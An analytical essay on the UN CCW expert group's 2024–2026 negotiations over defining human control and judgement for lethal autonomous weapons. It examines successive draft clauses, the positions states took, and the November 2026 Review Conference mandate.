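While the Pentagon left "appropriate" undefined, states in Geneva spent three years trying to specify what human control over an autonomous weapon involves. From 2024 to 2026 the GGE met for ten days a year to work on the rolling text, which its chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. The group adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The drafts are a fair test of what specifying the term can achieve, because one clause went through several versions and delegates explained what they wanted from each change.

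The fullest source for those explanations is the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from the last session. Speech-recognition software produced it, and the UN warns that such transcripts are not official records. They contain mistakes. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, the chair appears to describe a requirement of "controlling human judgment", but he almost certainly said "control and human judgement".

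### Control becomes a means of obeying the law

The November 2024 draft prohibited weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. That rule could have prohibited a weapon that only ever hit lawful targets.

By the CCW GGE on LAWS draft of 18 December 2025, the clause had changed to say that context-appropriate human judgement and control was "needed to ensure" that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law. This wording makes legal compliance the purpose of control. Of the purposes people have proposed, it is the one governments could most easily accept, since they all say they already comply. The draft dealt with accountability in a separate part and addressed concerns about human dignity with a few words about ethics. Its main clause therefore adopted one view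 of what control is for, although the dispute remained unsettled.

They also listed five measures through which states should ensure human judgement and control:

- A. People operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command, and a human assesses the legal obligations with due regard for ethical considerations.
- B. Those responsible for its use can "adequately" anticipate and control its effects, for example by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
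- C. The system cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention.
- D. People can deactivate it "in a timely manner", and/or it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
- E. It operates inside a defined perimeter and attacks only military objects.

The desert munition described earlier, which searched 20 square kilometres for 40 minutes without a data link, would do fairly well on this list. Its commander belonged to a chain of command and could assess the law before the launch. If nothing on board can alter the search area, the munition satisfies measure C. A timer would be enough for measure D, which allows a weapon that disables itself in place of one that people can switch off. The munition had a perimeter and a list of radar signals, although a civilian radar might match one of those signals. Measure B is the most doubtful, because a road crosses the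 area and the drone survey was hours old.

The list therefore cleared up much of the ambiguity of "control". A delegate who had taken the word to mean the ability to call off an attack could see that the draft didn't require this. Most of the remaining trouble came from "adequately", which is as vague as "meaningful" but easier to work with, because it applies to something people can estimate. Suppose civilian vehicles use the desert road at random. If an average of one an hour does so, the chance that at least one enters during the 40 minutes is about 49 per cent. If the average is one a day, the chance is about 3 per cent. The draft didn't specify how low the chance must be, but it made clear that the commander needs such an estimate.

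"Significantly" has the same weakness. In March 2026, *Box IV* (2026), by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, objected to "significant" in another part of the draft, which called for a fresh review of modifications with a significant impact on how a weapon finds and engages targets. A manufacturer that updates a weapon's software every week would have to decide each time whether the change was big enough to require a review.

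### Context gets its own paragraph

The chair issued another rolling text in June and a draft of the final report on 7 July, according to the list kept by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. In the July draft, paragraph 35 covered the applicable law, 36 the need for human judgement and control, 37 the context and 38 the measures. Many delegations treated the four paragraphs as a package, accepting a concession in one only in return for something in another.

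By then the expression no longer included the adjective "context-appropriate", and paragraph 37 dealt with context instead. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair had asked which contextual factors should decide the amount and timing of control. Paragraph 37 gave a partial answer by naming two kinds of factor: the circumstances of the operation, and what the complete weapon system is like and can do. This is more informative than an adjective, but it gives no guidance on how to weigh the factors against each other. An officer with a poor view of the target area and a very dependable weapon would know that both facts matter, but would still have to guess whether the weapon's dependability makes up for the poor view.

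Sri Lanka warned the GGE that armed forces could invoke the operational context to lower the standard whenever fighting became intense, and it wanted some parts of human control to be fixed. The United Arab Emirates instead wanted a text that avoided any single model for all circumstances. Naming the factors had made the text more specific but had not brought the two governments closer to agreement.

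The July draft also made clear that human judgement and control does not imply constant direct human control. Norway called this an important clarification, because the amount and kind of control that people need depend on the context. Drafters may be able to make a term less ambiguous by ruling out one reading, even when they can't agree on everything the term includes.

### Two words change places

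In the last session the chair suggested changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement", which removes an ambiguity. In the earlier phrase, "human" could describe both nouns or only "judgement", just as "old" in "old men and women" may or may not describe the women. In the new phrase it describes only "judgement", so the kind of control required is left unspecified.

Israel supported the change because it thought the old phrase "strongly invites" people to read it as requiring ongoing human control while the weapon operates. In its view, people might instead exercise judgement through the weapon's design, its operating limits and the planning of the mission. The UK argued that human mechanisms of control are only part of what the law may require, since some controls govern people and others govern equipment. Software that turns a drone back at a boundary would be an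 example of the second kind. The UK considered it essential that a human makes the legal judgements and that measures of control put them into effect.

Singapore also thought the edits moved in the right direction, and praised the attempt to reconcile different views of the human role. Panama preferred the original order. It said that human control was "not new or vague" but the product of more than ten years of discussion, and that the concept was needed to establish who is legally responsible when an attack goes wrong. It still offered to accept the chair's paragraph with an amendment from Ireland.

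Panama's argument doesn't show that "human control" isn't vague, because ten years of discussion can make a term familiar without making it precise. The dispute over word order does partly support Panama. These delegates knew which readings were available, and they wouldn't have argued over the position of an adjective if the phrase had meant nothing to them.

Pakistan said that people set a weapon's area, duration and target profile, so "control" without "human" might suggest that a machine could control itself. Finland's comments in the same discussion gave grounds for this worry. It pointed out that every weapon has a point of no return after which people cannot abort the attack, and added that an autonomous weapon's "onboard intelligence and self-control" could still do so. Finland may be right about the engineering, but a text that counted the weapon's self-control towards the requirement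 would have differed greatly from what campaigners meant in 2013.

### Repairing the clause

A second sentence in the chair's suggestion did identify human beings as the ones who exercise "control", "directly or indirectly", provided they determine from the attack's anticipated effects that the use will comply with the law.

"Directly or indirectly" makes "control" general rather than ambiguous. Governments had disagreed about whether steering a weapon and limiting it beforehand both count as control. Under this wording both do, just as "aunt" covers both a mother's sister and a father's sister. This ends the misunderstanding, but goes against those who wanted only the narrower sense. Sri Lanka called "indirect" a legal loophole that could let machines attack without active supervision.

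States objected to the proviso for opposite reasons. Norway feared that a single determination before activation would be enough, although the duty of constant care may require people to reassess when circumstances change. Pakistan similarly argued that if people exercise control "provided they determine" that the use is lawful, a state could meet the requirement by making that determination in good faith, regardless of whether it could restrain the weapon afterwards. Israel feared instead that the words would require a human determination for each specific use. It proposed deleting the determination and requiring only that the use comply with the law.

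Ireland tried to fix the weakness that Norway and Pakistan had identified. Its amendment would have required people to retain the capacity to give effect to their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore answered that this seemed to demand constant human control, which would contradict the idea of autonomy and be unworkable in air defence, where threats may arrive within seconds. Norway instead took the words to mean that whenever the law requires a judgement, people must be able to apply the result to the weapon at that time.

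The amendment was meant to close one gap but contained a new ambiguity. The desert munition fails on Singapore's reading because nobody could reach it after the launch. It fails on Norway's reading only if something happened during the flight that legally required the commander to reconsider, such as an ambulance stopping beside the radar. Finland would have deleted "throughout the operation of the system", which would have removed the ambiguity but also much of the reason for the amendment.

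### Measures without thresholds

Delegates put as much effort into the measures. The ICRC called them a minimum baseline and insisted that all of them were necessary for every autonomous weapon. It also said that they "don't prescribe specific thresholds". For instance, no measure sets a maximum search area or operating time.

The ICRC meant this description of the list to reassure governments that feared rigid rules, and it is accurate. The measures specify which quantities an army should limit, but not where to set the limits. A state that lets a munition search for 40 minutes and one that lets it search for 40 days have both limited the search's duration. A critic could condemn the second only by appealing to the general duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions.

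One of the ICRC's own proposals was more precise and would have limited autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks. Other objects become lawful targets only through their use, purpose or location, as when troops move into a farmhouse, and may be civilian again by the time the weapon strikes. Some objects would still be hard to classify, but a software engineer could implement this rule much more easily than one that relies on the word "adequately".

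The United States objected to the word "timely" in the measure on deactivation. It argued that IHL doesn't impose abstract time limits on weapons, and proposed measures "to the extent feasible" to neutralise a weapon that no longer serves the military purpose for which it was activated. The US modelled this on the CCW's protocol on mines, which treats precautions as feasible if they are practicable in the circumstances, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. "Feasible" therefore has a history in this treaty that "timely" lacks. But the two tests differ, because a munition may still be serving its military purpose when a school bus drives up to the target. For such cases, the US proposed a separate measure on redirecting, suspending or cancelling an engagement, again to the extent feasible.

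The US also objected that the word "can" was too weak in the chair's text, which asked that those responsible for a weapon "can" limit its effects. It argued that the law requires people to limit the effects as necessary, not just to be able to. The ICRC accepted the less demanding "can" and treated it as a reason why nobody should dilute the measures further.

Belgium found a gap in the measure on mission parameters, which allowed a substantial change if "a human" authorised it. Belgium pointed out that this could be any human, including an employee of the manufacturer who approves whatever the weapon proposes, and wanted to specify a human operating the system. The word "human" was too general here, although it had only one meaning and no troublesome borderline cases. Three or four more words would have fixed the problem.

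### Edits in the final days

On Thursday 3 September, with a day and a half left, the chair circulated a revised report and explained the changes, as a second United Nations transcript records. These changes and his suggestions from earlier in the week show how much small substitutions can alter a text's meaning.

| Before | After | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The system cannot "substantially" change its mission parameters | It cannot make "material" changes | Moves the vagueness from size to importance |
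| States ensure that people understand the weapon | States ensure that people *can* understand it | Easier to verify, but asks for less |
| Limits on the number of engagements | Limits on the "scale of operation" | More general |
| States "shall" not make or transfer weapons that cannot comply with the law | No paragraph | Leaves the matter to later negotiations |

The chair replaced "substantially" because it had "a certain level of unhelpful ambiguity". His complaint was mainly about what philosophers call vagueness, and "material" is vague too. But lawyers usually call a fact material if it could affect a decision, so readers can judge a change by whether it could have affected the commander's decision. Extending a search area by 100 metres across empty sand is probably immaterial, but extending it by the same distance into a village is material because the commander might have refused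 to authorise it.

Norway wanted to restore the deleted reference to the number of engagements. It accepted that "scale of operation" covered the idea, but thought that a limit on how many times a weapon may strike before somebody reauthorises it was very practical guidance. Denmark welcomed the deletion.

When drafters can't find suitably vague wording, they may drop a provision altogether, as happened with the paragraph on manufacture and transfer. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while the chair feared that "should" would weaken obligations that states already have. Few verbs fall between the two in strength, so the chair removed the paragraph, which Austria and Brazil regretted.

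Other deletions followed before the GGE adopted the report. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the adopted version cut the reference to ethical considerations, references to design and development, and all mention of predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch blames "certain states, including Russia and the United States", for insisting on changes to provisions that had wide support.

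Acheson (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, reports that participants in a January consultation noticed that predictability, traceability and reliability were missing from the December draft. They must have returned by the summer, because on 3 September Armenia thanked the chair for keeping safeguards on reliability. One delegation, unnamed in the United Nations transcript, had said that the terms were difficult because they have separate technical meanings, and that the important thing is for a system to be "sufficiently or adequately predictable and explainable" to inform human judgement.

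That is a sensible objection to listing the words without explanation, but deleting them has a drawback. A weapon is predictable if people can forecast what it will do, and reliable if it consistently does what they intend. It is explainable if they can learn why it selected a target, and traceable if investigators can later reconstruct how that happened. According to the chair, the adopted text still requires that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons. An army could meet this requirement with a weapon whose effects are easy to foresee but whose individual mistakes nobody can investigate. The four deleted terms needed thresholds, but keeping them might have required states to measure each property.

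The evidence about who was responsible points mostly to the US. Austria told the preparatory meeting that "a few delegations" had proposed changes, some of them fundamental, at the last minute, though it named nobody. The Lieber Institute notes that the US has consistently opposed fixed formulations about human control. But the American proposals on "can" and on assessing expected harm to civilians would have tightened the measures. The US seems to have wanted a stricter account of existing law, without anything that looked like an addition to it.

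### What the GGE adopted

On Friday evening the chair stopped the clock so the session could run past its deadline. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement on Saturday, before the text was public. None of the 128 parties to the CCW had blocked it.

According to the chair's later summary of the central clause, the report requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", and specifies how people exercise them and through which measures. The deletions had moved the paragraphs up, so the measures from paragraph 38 of the July draft were in paragraph 36 by the final evening.

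People soon described the result in different ways. Human Rights Watch welcomed its affirmation that "human control and judgment" are required, a wording that puts "human" back in front of "control". It also concluded that the text now covered only IHL, whereas Norway had said that a similar American phrase would include human rights law so far as it applies in armed conflict. The phrase "meaningful human control" had disappeared long before. Belgium reminded the meeting that many delegations, including its own, had started from that phrase and that "human judgement and control" was already their compromise. During the session, two organisations held a side event whose title referred to "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

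### A definition that states can reopen

The GGE also had to define the weapons. The December draft defines them as systems that can identify, select and engage a target by themselves. A further clause makes this definition "without prejudice to any future understanding" and mentions possible modifications and the possible exclusion of certain types of system. The clause remains in the final text.

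This responds directly to open texture. The drafters couldn't foresee every weapon, so they announced that the definition might change. In a working paper for the last session, the ICRC (2026) called the July version workable and warned states not to weaken it or reduce its scope. But the clause would let states widen the definition to cover a weapon that nobody had imagined, or narrow it to exempt one that their armies had come to rely on.

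Another United Nations transcript records that, hours before the adoption, the chair read out how the group understood the definition. On that understanding, a weapon falls under the definition because of what it can do, whatever its designers intended. Delegations had also asked about the phrase "specific group of targets", which the chair said refers to targets that the personnel themselves have picked out, such as a particular formation. If they specify only a class of targets and the system determines which members to attack, the system still counts as autonomous.

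Under the chair's explanation, the desert munition counts because its commander named only types of radar, while a swarm that a brigade sends against one particular tank formation apparently does not. But if the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, as in the case from Just Security, the explanation doesn't make clear whether they are still the group that the personnel picked out. EJIL: Talk!'s October 2026 article *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* is aptly subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?".

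### Leaving a question open on purpose

Some of the unclear wording in the drafts was intentional. During the last session, Ukraine noted that the text didn't entirely define control and judgement, and said that leaving a term undefined "can be a deliberate strategy". It added that states choosing this strategy should be aware that some states might exploit the gap to act against the spirit of the law. Ukraine therefore wanted to keep the criteria that came closest to a definition.

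Diplomats call the strategy *constructive ambiguity*. They choose words that each side can accept under its own reading, so that an unresolved dispute doesn't block the whole agreement. The best-known example is UN Security Council Resolution 242 of 1967, which calls on Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". Because the English text has no "the" before "territories", Israel could argue that it didn't have to leave all of them. Others read the French text, *des territoires*, as meaning all of them. The resolution passed unanimously, and people still argue about the missing article.

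States in the GGE disagreed over whether the measures on its list should be obligatory. The ICRC and Bangladesh wanted all of them to be. Canada denied that they were existing or cumulative obligations, and Israel proposed saying that states "can include, where appropriate," the listed items. The chair came up with an introductory line that, Norway said approvingly, "neither states that the elements are mandatory nor that they are optional". Pakistan had wanted an obligation but was prepared to accept this compromise, saying, "If we cannot make it mandatory, let's not make it optional either."

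The legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a different way of agreeing in his 1995 article "Incompletely Theorized Agreements". People often agree on what to do in a particular case, or on a modest rule, while disagreeing about the deeper reasons. Judges with opposed theories of punishment can pass the same sentence. Sunstein thought this helps a divided society live under common laws, because people don't have to settle the argument about first principles and the losers keep their self-respect. Conversely, he noticed that people can accept an abstract principle, such as a constitutional guarantee of equality, and disagree about what it requires in particular cases.

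Both patterns occur in the Geneva text. The December draft's ban on using weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit is an example of the first. One government can support the ban to protect civilians and another because such a weapon might hit its own troops, and both will understand it in much the same way. The statement that control and human judgement are "needed" is an example of the second. Denmark thinks some human involvement is always necessary to comply with the law, while Australia regards control and human judgement as a means of complying, not a separate obligation. Both can accept "needed" but require different things of the same weapon.

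An officer can follow an agreement on definite measures without knowing why governments made it. If governments agree only on wording that they interpret differently, the officer has to ask whose interpretation applies. Drafters can therefore disagree about the purpose of control and still write a usable text, as long as they agree on definite measures.

### Türkiye's understanding

Türkiye said it was ready to join the consensus "on the clear understanding" that the elements create no new legal obligations. It had planned to deliver this statement after the adoption but did so a few hours earlier, and asked the chair to include it in the record and publish it.

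In Türkiye's view, references to control and human judgement set no standard beyond existing IHL and don't require constant direct control. Türkiye also holds that the measure on mission parameters does not rule out autonomous functions, such as navigation and self-protection, within limits that a human has already authorised. If a drone on a reconnaissance flight fires at a crew aiming at it, Türkiye might call this authorised self-protection, while another government might see an attack that no human had considered.

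Türkiye also said that it understood "must" in the text to apply to each state only to the extent of that state's existing obligations. Türkiye is not a party to the 1977 protocol that requires legal reviews of new weapons, and it said that each state should carry out the reviews mentioned in the text in accordance with its own obligations. A reader who hadn't heard the statement could easily think that the text requires every state to carry out the same reviews.

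Türkiye and Austria both joined the consensus. Türkiye said that the group's work should be neither a step towards a legally binding instrument nor the basis for one. A few days later, Austria told the preparatory meeting that the same elements should now serve as the basis for negotiating a protocol.

The government stated its reading openly, which is less dangerous than keeping it secret because other governments know what to expect and can object. If states later put the same words into a treaty, lawyers could consult the statement as part of the drafting history. It would show that at least one government had accepted the words but not the meaning others gave them, which would weaken any claim that every government had agreed on the stricter reading.

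### What the agreement gained and what it cost

The main benefit of the text is that governments that want a treaty and governments that oppose one have both accepted a definition, some restrictions and a connection between human judgement and lawful use. A more exact text would probably have failed, as the paragraph on manufacture did. Presenting the report, the chair conceded that the differences among states "have not disappeared" but thought they no longer prevented states from finding common ground. Negotiators can also now argue about narrower points, such as whether "throughout" means continuously, which they are more likely to resolve than what "meaningful" means.

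The drawback is that each government can keep its own reading. Russia welcomed the report and, in the same speech, repeated that states should decide the forms and methods of human control for themselves. Russia was in effect asking for what Austria warned against at the same meeting: "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations".

The text may also help to legitimise what armies already do. The ICRC told the GGE that the measures were not onerous because they reflect existing military practice with all weapons, "including existing autonomous weapons". But if a list describes current practice and sets no thresholds, an army with a disputed weapon can tick every item and cite a consensus of 128 states. Enemark's doubts about the Harpy, for example, would have no obvious place on the list, since the Harpy's area and flight time are limited.

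Writing down existing practice at least discourages armies from doing worse in future when the requirement rules something out, such as weapons that change their own mission parameters. Requirements that say what to limit but not by how much discourage this less, because a government can relax its practice a long way and still meet them.

Open wording favours governments that want to keep a weapon, because they need only one defensible reading that allows it, while governments that want to stop the weapon must persuade everybody, including its owner, to adopt the reading that forbids it. Without a court to choose between the two readings, open wording in the CCW tends to preserve what armies already do. The September text is therefore more useful as a starting point for negotiations than it would be as a finished rule.

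### The Review Conference of November 2026

The GGE had recommended that the CCW's Seventh Review Conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

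That was not enough under the consensus rule. The US preferred voluntary norms, and Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing IHL already governs these weapons. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the "watered-down agreement" to opposition from large arms producers like these two. On 21 November the conference gave the GGE a mandate to elaborate an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. It left the choice between a binding protocol and a non-binding framework until after the drafting.

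The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, defended the result as a significant step forward after more than ten years of talks. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. It again called for rules that preserve "meaningful human control", a phrase the drafters had given up.

Delegates could agree on the word "instrument" because it covers both a treaty and a set of guidelines, but that breadth will make the next two years of drafting harder. A government may accept "timely" or "material" in guidelines that it is free to interpret, but insist on a definition if the same word could put it in breach of a treaty. Until states choose the legal form, negotiators will have to decide how exact each clause should be without knowing whether it will be legally binding.
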